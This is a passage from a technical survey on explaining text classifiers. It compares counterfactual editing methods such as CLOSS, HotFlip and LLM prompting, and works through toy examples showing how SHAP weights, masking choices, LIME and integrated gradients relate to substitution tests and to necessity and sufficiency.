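When Pope and Fern removed the Shapley values from CLOSS, its failure rate on short film reviews with a BERT classifier rose from 4.1% to 11.6%, and the share of tokens it changed rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. The full method needed 537 classifier runs per review on average. An improved version of HotFlip needed 234 and failed almost as rarely (4.5%), but it changed more tokens (4.2%). Eight people ranked the edits by grammatical correctness, giving CLOSS an average rank of 1.54 and HotFlip 2.50.

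HotFlip, MiCE and CLOSS all need the classifier's gradients, so they don't work on a service that returns only scores or labels.

### Prompting a language model

The simplest alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model for the edit. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this method, which it calls FIZLE. The "naive" prompt contains the text, its label, the desired label and an instruction to make minimal changes. In the "guided" version, the language model first lists the words that may have caused the label, then changes as few of them as possible. The language model has no access to the classifier in either version.

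With naive prompts, GPT-4 flipped a classifier's decision for 99.6% of film reviews, 84.4% of news articles sorted by topic and 78.0% of sentence pairs in SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the high rates came from heavy rewriting. GPT-4o-mini flipped every film review, but its edits amounted to 64% of the text's length. Guided prompts reduced the edits to 41% and still flipped 98.6% of the reviews. For news articles, guided prompts raised the similarity of GPT-4o's edited texts to the originals from 0.41 to 0.74 but lowered the flip rate from 90.1% to 62.5%.

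As with antonyms, a flip does not show whether removing the old words or adding the new ones changed the decision. If a model rewrote "A great, moving film" as "A dull, tedious film", the toy classifier's decision would flip only because the praise was removed.

### How the methods compared in 2024

McAleese and Keane tested five methods on BERT classifiers, with 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. SST-2 consists of short film-review sentences, and QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. HotFlip and CLOSS could change at most 30% of the tokens. They used a simpler version of CLOSS that doesn't shift the text's internal representation. FIZLE used GPT-4-Turbo, and Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to rewrite sentences.

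Similarity in the table runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for smaller edits. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the language model GPT-2 to predict, so lower values are supposed to indicate more natural text. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at each step.

| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, QNLI | Similarity, SST-2 | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
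|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| FIZLE-naive | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE-guided | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |

CLOSS had the highest flip rate on both datasets, and the language models that wrote whole sentences had the lowest perplexity. On SST-2, HotFlip made the smallest edits but flipped far fewer decisions than CLOSS and produced the least natural text.

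FIZLE-naive's flip rate was 0.88 on SST-2 but 0.42 on QNLI. McAleese and Keane suggest that on some datasets one cannot tell which tokens matter without the classifier's gradients. Consistent with this, Pope and Fern observed that CLOSS could often flip QNLI decisions by changing a few words shared by the question and the sentence, which suggests that the classifiers relied heavily on overlapping words. A language model may edit the sentence so that it no longer answers the question but leave most of the overlap in place, so the decision stays the same.

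The comparison was also uneven because HotFlip and CLOSS check partial edits against the classifier throughout the search, while FIZLE submits a single attempt.

### Fluency and the value of complex editors

Perplexity was a poor guide to what people consider fluent. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) edited sentences from the US central bank that a classifier had labelled as signalling tighter policy, looser policy or neither. PPLM, which steers GPT-2 towards the new label, had by far the lowest perplexity, at 37. RELITC, which masks important words and fills the gaps one by one, had the highest, at 101. Yet central-bank employees rated PPLM 2.26 out of 5 for fluency and RELITC 3.90, partly because PPLM's text often broke off mid-sentence.

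Non-experts' fluency ratings of 100 sentences had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.06) and a weak one with edit size (−0.21). Smaller edits tended to be rated as more fluent, so minimality and fluency need not conflict. RELITC made the smallest edits and had the highest flip rate, 0.74 compared with 0.51 for PPLM and 0.34 for Polyjuice. But the experts found RELITC's sentences implausible (2.12 out of 5), partly because it misused technical terms.

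Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023), in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box*, asked whether complex editors are worth the trouble. Two of the methods they tested, xSPELLS and cfGAN, turn the text into a vector in a latent space (a numerical representation that people cannot read), change the vector and convert it back into text. The others edit the words directly. The researchers wrote two of these themselves, including Growing Net, which takes replacements such as synonyms and antonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. It tries 2,000 random edits with one replacement, then 2,000 with two, and so on until the decision flips.

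With a BERT-type classifier of film-review sentences, Growing Net flipped 90% of decisions, xSPELLS 91% and cfGAN 48%. For fake-news headlines, the rates were 88%, 77% and 9%. Growing Net also made smaller edits than the latent-space methods, because a small step in the latent space can produce a very different sentence. For example, cfGAN turned "This is one of Polanski's best films" into "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all", while Growing Language, the other new method, only changed "best" to "worst". cfGAN still had the best perplexity of all the methods, which is another reason to distrust that measure.

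Spam messages were an exception. xSPELLS flipped 91% of decisions and Growing Net flipped 84%, and the gap was much wider with two simpler classifiers. Delaunay and colleagues point to the special characters and informal language of text messages, which a dictionary is unlikely to cover.

### Checking edits with the classifier

Since 2024, researchers have narrowed the gap in flip rates by letting prompted models use the classifier's decisions. In *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) had a language model write several edits and ran the classifier on all of them. Of the edits that flipped the decision, they kept the one closest to the original text. This method needs only the classifier's labels, not its gradients. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.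 Distance is the average number of token edits.

| Method | Film reviews: flip rate | Film reviews: distance | SNLI: flip rate | SNLI: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, one attempt | 0.93 | 46.2 | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1, best of several | 0.99 | 34.6 | 0.84 | 3.7 |
| MiCE | 1.00 | 38.5 | 0.85 | 5.6 |

Selecting from five attempts for each review and ten for each SNLI pair improved both flip rate and minimality. A small model with a simple prompt thus nearly matched MiCE's flip rates with smaller edits and no training. But the remaining SNLI failures must be concentrated in particular pairs, because more than 99% of pairs would have flipped if each of the ten attempts had an independent 45% chance of success.

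iFlip adds feedback between attempts. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, have a language model propose an edit and test it on the classifier. If the decision doesn't flip, the model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words or the model's own written criticism. The loop stops at the first success, because further rewriting sometimes undid a flip.

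With Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and written criticism, iFlip flipped 90% of news-topic decisions, compared with 42% for FIZLE's naive prompt. For SNLI, where iFlip edited only the second sentence of each pair, it flipped 68%, compared with 53%. Across all models and datasets, iFlip's flip rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of the three prompting methods it was compared with, but its edits were 4.95% less similar to the original texts. Similarity fell more for news topics, from 0.71 to 0.53 with Llama 3.3. Three people who rated edits of ten news articles also preferred iFlip, but the sample was very small.

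Most of the gain seems to come from repeated attempts. With OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, the naive prompt flipped 31% of news-topic decisions. Retrying flipped 74%, whether the model received written criticism or no feedback. For SNLI edits to the first sentence, feedback raised the rate from 51% to 64%, but feedback naming randomly chosen words raised it to 67%.

Wang and colleagues did not compare iFlip with CLOSS or MiCE, so their results don't show whether it outperforms the gradient-based methods. Larger models did not always do better. For edits to the second SNLI sentence, OLMo 2 flipped 77% of decisions with written criticism, while Llama 3.3, which is ten times its size, flipped 68%.

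A high flip rate also doesn't show that the edits changed what the classifier relied on. Nguyen and colleagues found that language models produced successful edits mainly for accurate classifiers, because they used what they had already learned about the task. A language model can rewrite a negative review as a positive one, and an accurate classifier will label it positive. Eshuijs and colleagues' classifier had learned to associate an actor's name with negative reviews. A language model could flip its decision by replacing the criticism with enough praise, while leaving the name in place.

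## What does a SHAP weight say about a word?

SHAP weights divide a classifier's original score among the words of the text, which a search for edits that flip the decision doesn't do. The weights estimate values that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to divide what a group of players earns together. For a text classifier, the players are the words and the earnings are the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the method SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". They also pointed out that six existing methods explain a score in the same form, as a constant plus one number for each feature.

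### An average over all orders

Take a text with n words, and let v(S) be the classifier's score when only the words in the set S are visible and the rest are masked. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other words, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of words in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when word i becomes visible alongside the words in S.

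The first bracket comes from counting the orders in which words can be revealed. If we start with the fully masked text and reveal its n words one at a time, there are n! possible orders. In |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of them, exactly the words in S appear before word i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when word i appears, with every order counted equally.

The four words in "A great, moving film" have 24 possible orders. The toy classifier ignores masks, so the fully masked sentence has log-odds of −1. Whichever of "great" and "moving" comes first in an order raises the log-odds to 1, and the other adds nothing.

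| Order | "great" adds | "moving" adds | "A" and "film" add |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" before "moving" (12 orders) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "moving" before "great" (12 orders) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Great" and "moving" each have a weight of 1, and "A" and "film" have a weight of 0. The weights add up to 2, which is the score of the sentence (1) minus the score of the fully masked sentence (−1). Each weight of 1 is an average of two quite different cases, and neither word adds exactly 1 in any order.

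The calculation works the same way in probabilities. The fully masked sentence has a probability of 0.269, and the first word of praise raises it to 0.731. Each word gets half of the 0.462 difference, so "great" and "moving" each have a weight of about 0.23.

### Four properties

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that has all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the weights add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the fully masked text.
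- Symmetry: two words that always add the same amount to the same set of other words have equal weights, as "great" and "moving" do.
- Null player: a word that never changes the score has a weight of 0, as "film" does here.
- Additivity: if one classifier's score is the sum of two other classifiers' scores, its weights are the sums of their weights.

Lundberg and Lee call efficiency "local accuracy" and replace symmetry and additivity with "consistency". Consistency requires that a word's weight doesn't fall when the classifier changes so that the word adds at least as much as before to every subset of the other words.

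Efficiency makes a set of SHAP weights easy to check. *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, in the SHAP documentation, applies SHAP to a classifier that sorts short messages by emotion. For "i didnt feel humiliated", the log-odds of "sadness" are 5.63. The base value, which is the log-odds for the fully masked text, is −1.84. The weights are 6.54 for "humiliated", 1.22 for "feel", −0.20 for "i" and −0.09 for "didnt". Adding them to the base value gives 5.63, as efficiency requires.

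The small weight of "didnt" suggests that the classifier largely ignores the negation, but it doesn't prove this, because a word can also get a weight near zero by raising the score in some subsets and lowering it in others. Nor does the fact that the weights add up correctly show that each one is right. In the toy sentence, weights of 2 for "great" and 0 for "moving" would also add up correctly, and only symmetry rules them out.

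The four properties also take v(S) as given, so they do not determine how to mask a word. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score over what the hidden words might have been, given the visible words. This resembles the average that Harbecke and Alt estimated for a single gap. As a shortcut, SHAP's software for text scores only one masked version of the text for each subset.

### Log-odds or probabilities

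Efficiency holds for both log-odds and probabilities, but the weights can give different impressions. In the toy classifier, "A great flop" has log-odds of −2. "Great" has a weight of 2 and "flop" a weight of −3, because they change the log-odds by those amounts whichever is added first. In probabilities, "great" adds 0.46 if it is added before "flop" but only 0.10 if it is added after, because the sigmoid function is flatter at the lower log-odds that "flop" produces. Its weight is 0.28, and that of "flop" is −0.43. The classifier's rule adds the two words' effects in log-odds, but on the probability scale each word's contribution appears to depend on the other.

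SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* explains the same film reviews in both probabilities and log-odds. One review calls a film worth renting but finds nothing in it that really impresses. In probabilities, "Worth" has the largest weight (0.164), and "but" has −0.114. In log-odds, "but" has the largest weight in absolute value (−1.74), ahead of "Worth" (1.25). Part of the change may come from the software grouping the words differently in the two runs. The documentation recommends log-odds because probabilities "are not additive". This is a good reason when a classifier adds up evidence in log-odds, but SHAP weights computed from probabilities still add up to the right total.

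### Sampling and KernelSHAP

Calculating a SHAP weight exactly requires the score of every subset of words, which is practical only for very short texts. The simplest approximation is to draw some word orders at random, reveal the words in each order, and average the change in score when a given word is revealed.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the weights together with a linear regression:

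1. Draw subsets of the words, and mask the words outside each subset.
2. Run the classifier on each masked text.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from a constant and one number for each visible word.
4. Use those numbers as the SHAP weights.

The regression has to give the right importance to each subset. For a subset with k of the n words visible, the importance is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

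where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives infinite importance to the empty subset and the full text, so the linear model must match both scores exactly. With four words, a subset with one or three visible words has an importance of 1/4, and a subset with two has 1/8. Very small and very large subsets count most because they show words nearly alone or nearly in their full context.

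Fitting the regression to all 16 subsets of the toy sentence gives the weights calculated above (1, 1, 0 and 0), but the resulting linear model doesn't fit every subset. When only "great" is visible, it predicts log-odds of −1 + 1 = 0, but the classifier's log-odds are 1. The linear model can therefore mispredict the score of a partly masked text even when its SHAP weights are correct.

With few samples, the weights can also depend heavily on chance. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a BERT classifier's decisions on 500 Yelp reviews five times, changing only the random seed. They compared the word rankings from different runs using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

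| Method | Correlation between runs | Shared words in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 samples, a common choice, two runs on the same review shared only about one of their top five words. Agreement was worse for longer texts and had already dropped considerably at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues think this happens because single words and short phrases can have large effects, and a small sample may miss the combinations that reveal them. They also trained a second model to predict the weights directly, which takes less than 50 milliseconds per text. It gives a text the same weights every time, but it learned from the estimates based on 25 random orders and may reproduce their errors.

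SHAP software can give a word a weight of exactly 0 even though the word affects the score. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) note in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* that the SHAP implementation they used penalizes non-zero weights by default, which can produce such zeros. Lundberg and Lee's proof requires a regression without a penalty.

### Groups of words

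For text, the SHAP software typically uses another method, the partition explainer. It arranges the words in a hierarchy, with small groups inside larger ones. It divides the score between the largest groups, then divides each group's share between its parts, and so on down to single tokens. The results are called Owen values, after a related idea in game theory. According to the SHAP documentation, if the hierarchy is balanced, the number of classifier runs grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with every extra token.

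The grouping alone can change the weights. In "A great, great, moving film", any one of the three words of praise is enough to raise the toy classifier's log-odds by 2, and the ordinary Shapley value of each is 2/3. If the hierarchy puts the two occurrences of "great" in one group and "moving" in another, each group gets 1, so each "great" has a weight of 1/2 and "moving" has a weight of 1. The grouping makes no difference for a classifier that just adds up the effects of its words.

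The partition explainer can also stop before it reaches single tokens and treat a whole passage as one unit, because users often want an explanation with fewer classifier runs than the text has tokens. In an example from SHAP's *text plot*, 82 tokens of a review of the television series *Bromwell High* share a single weight of 1.31. When the software summarises weights across many texts, it divides a large group's weight equally among its tokens, which here gives each token 0.016. These equal shares come from one measurement of the passage, so they are not evidence about any particular word in it.

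Tokens cause a similar problem when they are parts of words. A word's weight is usually the sum of its tokens' weights, which keeps the total correct but can differ from the weight the word would have as a single unit. Suppose a tokenizer splits "moving" into "mov" and "ing", and the toy classifier recognises the word only when both parts are visible. "Great" now adds 2 unless both parts are already there, as they are in a third of the orders, so its weight rises from 1 to 1.33. "Mov" and "ing" have weights of 0.33 each, so the weight of "moving" falls from 1 to 0.67. Masking whole words avoids this, as does using a hierarchy that keeps the parts of a word together.

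### How the mask changes the weights

Researchers applying SHAP to text have used different masks in place of hidden words. Yang and colleagues used padding tokens, while *More Than Words* (2021) used the token for unknown words. According to its documentation, the SHAP software uses the tokenizer's own mask token by default, or three dots if there isn't one. It can also replace a run of hidden words with a single mask.

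The mask itself can affect the weights if the classifier responds to it. The toy classifier ignores masks, but suppose it subtracted 0.5 from the log-odds for each one. The original sentence has no masks, so its log-odds are still 1, but the fully masked sentence now has log-odds of −3. Revealing any word removes a mask, which adds 0.5, so "great" and "moving" now have weights of 1.5 each, and "A" and "film" have weights of 0.5 each. "A" and "film" now appear to support the positive decision, although replacing either with another neutral word would still leave the log-odds unchanged.

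Real classifiers respond to masks. The sentiment classifier in SHAP's documentation gives "I like this movie." log-odds of 5.16. Replacing "like" and "this" with a mask token each lowers the log-odds to 0.60, while replacing both words with a single set of three dots lowers them only to 4.22. The two words therefore seem to contribute 4.56 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. That difference is large for a choice many users never make consciously, although this is only one of the subsets that go into the weights, and the number of masks changed along with their form.

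The mask also changes the base value, and so the total that the weights must add up to. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared a model's output for texts made up only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens. For 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so the length of the text mattered too. The paper argues for mask tokens because their output is closer to zero in longer texts. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) also argues for them, because the model's internal representation of padding could happen to lie close to that of a meaningful word. Neither argument shows that a mask token is neutral in every sentence, and heavily masked texts may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

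### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. It gives more importance to texts close to the original and limits the explanation to a chosen number of words. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values, so its weights need not add up to the right total. If LIME counted only texts with one word missing, "great" and "moving" would both have a weight of 0 in the toy sentence, because removing either word alone doesn't change the score. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier distinguished posts about atheism from those about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME highlighted "Posting", a word from the message headers. It occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the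 atheism class.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the classifier's gradients instead of removing words. It moves in a straight line from a neutral input x′, called the baseline, to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

weightᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For text, x consists of the numerical vectors that represent the words, and the baseline can be a vector of zeros. The weights add up to the score minus the baseline score, so this method also has a form of efficiency. If "great" and "moving" rise together from 0 to 1 in the toy classifier, each has a gradient of 2 until the halfway point and 0 after that. Both have a weight of 1, the same as with SHAP. But the methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated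 gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each set fixes the path in advance.

### Using SHAP to study a classifier's mistakes

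Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a detector of toxic comments. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on another 4,000. Its accuracy was 94%, but most comments were harmless. It flagged 314 comments as toxic, 118 of them wrongly, and missed 120 toxic comments.

In the false positives examined, the SHAP weights were concentrated on single trigger words, such as swear words or political terms, even though the comments weren't toxic in context. One false positive was a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses". In the toxic comments that the classifier missed, the weights were small and spread out, which fits insults that are implied rather than stated. Integrated gradients spread its weights over more words than SHAP did.

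These findings suggest that the classifier relies too much on individual words, but the evidence is limited. Dhara and Sheth chose representative examples and did not report how many of the 118 false positives showed the pattern. They also did not replace the trigger words to see whether the decision flipped. The paper sometimes attributes the classifier's mistakes to SHAP, but SHAP only divides up a score that the classifier has already computed.

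Similar patterns appear in other tasks. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a phishing detector built on Google's Gemma language model accepted a professional-looking newsletter as legitimate. The large weights of "Security" and "Industry News" towards "legitimate" outweighed the evidence from "FREE" and "SPONSOR". In *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), the word "illegal" had an average weight of 0.35 in sentences a classifier correctly flagged as biased and 0.14 in sentences it wrongly flagged.

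In the sentences wrongly flagged in the news-bias study, many of the words with the largest weights counted against bias, yet the classifier gave an average probability of 0.80 that the sentences were biased. The paper suggests that this may be due to interactions between words, which it says word-level weights cannot capture. SHAP weights do include interactions, though not separately, because efficiency requires the weights to add up to the difference between the classifier's output and the base value. If the calculation was accurate, the support for "biased" must come from the other words in those sentences or from a high base value.

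## Why do substitution tests and SHAP weights disagree?

In "A great, moving film", the word "film" has a SHAP weight of 0, but changing it to "flop" flips the toy classifier's decision. "Great" has a SHAP weight of 1, but masking it changes neither the score nor the decision. These results are all correct. A substitution adds a word as well as removing one and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, while SHAP masks different parts of the sentence in turn. A flip is also a change in the decision, while SHAP weights explain the score.

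### Removing one word and adding another

SHAP compares each word with a mask, so a mask is the natural intermediate step for splitting a substitution effect in two:

f(x) − f(x[i→w]) = [f(x) − f(x[i→mask])] + [f(x[i→mask]) − f(x[i→w])]

The first bracket is the effect of removing the old word, and the second is the effect of adding the new one. If the classifier responds to the mask itself, that response changes both brackets but cancels out in the sum.

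| Sentence and edit | Removing the old word | Adding the new word | Substitution effect | SHAP weight of the old word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great, moving film: film → flop | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A great, moving film: great → terrible | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A great film: great → terrible | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The whole effect of changing "film" to "flop" comes from "flop", so the changed prediction doesn't contradict a weight of 0 for "film". We also couldn't have predicted the change from that weight, because when SHAP uses masks to explain "A great, moving film", it never runs the classifier on a text that contains "flop". Another classifier that treated "flop" as praise would have identical SHAP weights if it gave the same scores to the sentence and all its masked versions.

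This changes if the calculation fills hidden positions with likely words, which is closer to Lundberg and Lee's definition. If "flop" fills the last position 5% of the time and every other filler is neutral, "film" gets a weight of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

One can also compute the SHAP weights of the edited sentence. In "A great, moving flop", "flop" has a weight of −3 and the other weights are unchanged, so the change from 0 to −3 at that position matches the substitution effect. In "A terrible, moving film", "terrible" has a weight of −3, which is 4 less than the weight of "great", but the substitution lowers the score by only 3 because "moving" is now the only word of praise and its weight rises from 1 to 2. Efficiency guarantees that the weights of the whole sentence fall by 3 in total, but not that all of the change appears at the edited position.

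### One context or many

Even when a word is simply deleted, not replaced, the effect can differ from its SHAP weight, as with "great" in the toy sentence, because the weight averages the word's effect over many contexts.

In a text of n words, a given word comes last in 1/n of all orders, and only those orders correspond to masking that word in the otherwise full text. This is 6 of the 24 orders for "great", but only one in 200 for a word in a 200-word review. The difference doesn't matter if the words contribute independently, because each word then adds the same amount in every context, but if they interact, the effect in the full text can be far from the average.

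Different rules can therefore produce the same weights. The table compares the toy classifier, where either word of praise adds 2, with two variants.

| Rule for "great" and "moving" | SHAP weights | Effect of masking "great" alone | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word adds 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | no |
| Each word adds 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | yes |
| The two words add 2 only together | 1 and 1 | 2 | yes |

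In the second row, the log-odds fall to exactly 0, which is not above the threshold. Masking one word distinguishes the three rules, while the SHAP weights don't. But single-word tests miss redundant words, as under the first rule. Under the third rule, the separate effects of the two words add up to 4, twice what the words contribute together.

### Scores and decisions

A word can change the score without affecting the decision. In "A terrible flop", unmasking either "terrible" or "flop" lowers the toy classifier's log-odds by 3, and unmasking the other has no further effect, so each word has a SHAP weight of −1.5. But the log-odds are already −1 when the whole sentence is masked, so the decision is negative whichever words are visible.

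Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that explaining a score and explaining a decision are different tasks, and they use three small systems to show why. Each has three features that are all present, and each decides "yes" when its score is at least 1. The first system is the one from their search example:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

| Order | A₁ adds | A₂ adds | A₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
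| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 10 |

A₃ has the largest weight but never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the score is at least 1 even without A₃. If both are absent, the score is 0 with or without it.

Applying SHAP to the decision, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, removes the misleading weight of A₃, but the weights still don't show what would flip the decision. In the first system, whichever of A₁ and A₂ comes first adds 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the second system, the score is A₁A₂, so both features have to be present. Whichever comes last adds 1, and the weights are the same. Yet removing either feature flips the second system's decision, while the first system's decision flips only when both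 are removed.

The third system has a more complicated rule:

score = A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

The score is 1 when all three features are present and 0 when only two are, so removing any single feature flips the decision. A₃ still has a SHAP weight of 0 because its contributions average to 0 over the six orders in which the features can be added. It adds 1 in the two orders where it comes last, subtracts 1 in the two where it comes second, and adds nothing in the two where it comes first.

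| System | Weights computed on the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ and A₂ together |
| Second | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ alone; A₂ alone |
| Third | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ alone; A₂ alone; A₃ alone |

A₃ has a weight of 0 in the first two systems because it never affects the decision, but in the third because its effects cancel out. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in SHAP, since its designers meant it to explain predictions rather than decisions.

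Their case studies show that such cases also occur with real data, all of it tabular rather than text. In the first study, a logistic regression model predicted each applicant's probability of default, and a simulated lender refused those above 23%. SHAP ranked the same features highest for two of the refused loans, but one loan had six counterfactual explanations and the other fifteen, with only one in common. For the second loan, the researchers then allowed changes only to the loan amount and the applicant's income. Each had a SHAP weight of 0.5, and changing either to its average value would have secured the loan. When they lowered the lender's threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights stayed at 0.5.

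The explanations also depended on the replacement values. One applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, so the amount alone could explain the refusal. The researchers then replaced each feature with the value expected for similar applicants who had been approved. The loan was only $123 above that value, and the applicant's income was the sole explanation.

In another study, a model used people's Facebook Likes to choose whom to show an advertisement for people over 50. It gave a 34-year-old a 42% probability of being over 50, just above the threshold of 41.1%. Five SHAP runs produced different lists of the user's three most important Likes, and only Paul McCartney was on all five. The counterfactual search found that removing any one of five Likes would flip the decision: Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen or the page *Brain Pickings*. Part of this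 disagreement was sampling error, because SHAP's top three became stable with eight times as many samples. The user was also very close to the threshold, so it is unsurprising that removing a single Like could flip the decision.

The last study simulated a charity that chose which households to write to. The system multiplied the predicted probability of a donation by its predicted size. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP weight for the predicted donation, but this feature appeared in all six explanations of the decision to write. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think positive and negative effects had partly cancelled out, as in their third system. However, the SHAP weight was for only one of the two models, which may also partly explain the mismatch.

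### Necessity and sufficiency

Since one number can't convey both what a feature can change and what it can preserve, some researchers measure the two separately. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define them as follows:

- Necessity: how often the decision changes when the feature changes and everything else stays the same.
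- Sufficiency: how often the decision stays the same when the feature keeps its value and everything else changes.

If we consider only masking, "great" is sufficient but not necessary in the toy sentence. The decision is positive whenever "great" is visible, but it stays positive when only "great" is masked. If the classifier required both words of praise, "great" would be necessary but not sufficient. Its SHAP weight is 1 under either classifier.

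Both measures depend on which changes are allowed. For example, if the rest of the toy sentence could change to include "flop", "great" would no longer be fully sufficient.

Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods look for necessary features, while LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring sufficiency. They checked the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, using 200 test cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. To measure necessity, they let a counterfactual search change only one feature and recorded the share of requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they fixed that feature, let the search change all the others, and recorded how much this share fell compared with a search that could change every feature.

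The top-ranked features were mostly neither necessary nor sufficient. In the German-Credit dataset, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always flipped the decision. Sufficiency was close to 0 for both German-Credit and the income dataset, Adult-Income, because the search could nearly always flip the decision without changing a given top-ranked feature.

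These numbers make the rankings look worse than they are. German-Credit has 20 features, so the test compares one feature with 17. Necessity also generally followed the rankings, with higher-ranked features flipping more decisions. The main exception was Adult-Income's education feature, which LIME usually ranked second.

The measure also depends on how many different counterfactuals the search has to find. In the LendingClub dataset, the lender's own grade for each loan dominated the rankings, and changing LIME's top feature almost always produced one counterfactual. The success rate fell quickly when the researchers asked for more. But the grade has only seven levels, so it can be changed in at most six ways, and a search that changes only the grade cannot find eight different counterfactuals, however strongly the model relies on it.

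Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by counting how often each one changed in counterfactuals. On the German-Credit dataset, the scores from DiCE, a search method that favours varied counterfactuals, had a correlation below 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP. In 98% of test cases, the top two features by DiCE's count were ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. Varied counterfactuals have to change many different features, so the count partly reflects the design of the search.

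For text, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) measured both properties in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. In their example, "I hate women", a good hate-speech detector should treat "women" as necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not treat the word as sufficient, because merely mentioning women is harmless.

Their method masks random sets of words and has a version of GPT-2 fill the gaps. To estimate a word's necessity, it replaces sets that include the word and records how often the prediction changes. To estimate the word's sufficiency, it replaces sets that leave the word in place and records how often the prediction stays the same. The researchers trained the gap-filling model only on harmless text. Otherwise, the model might add an insult next to "women", and "women" would seem sufficient because of the insult.

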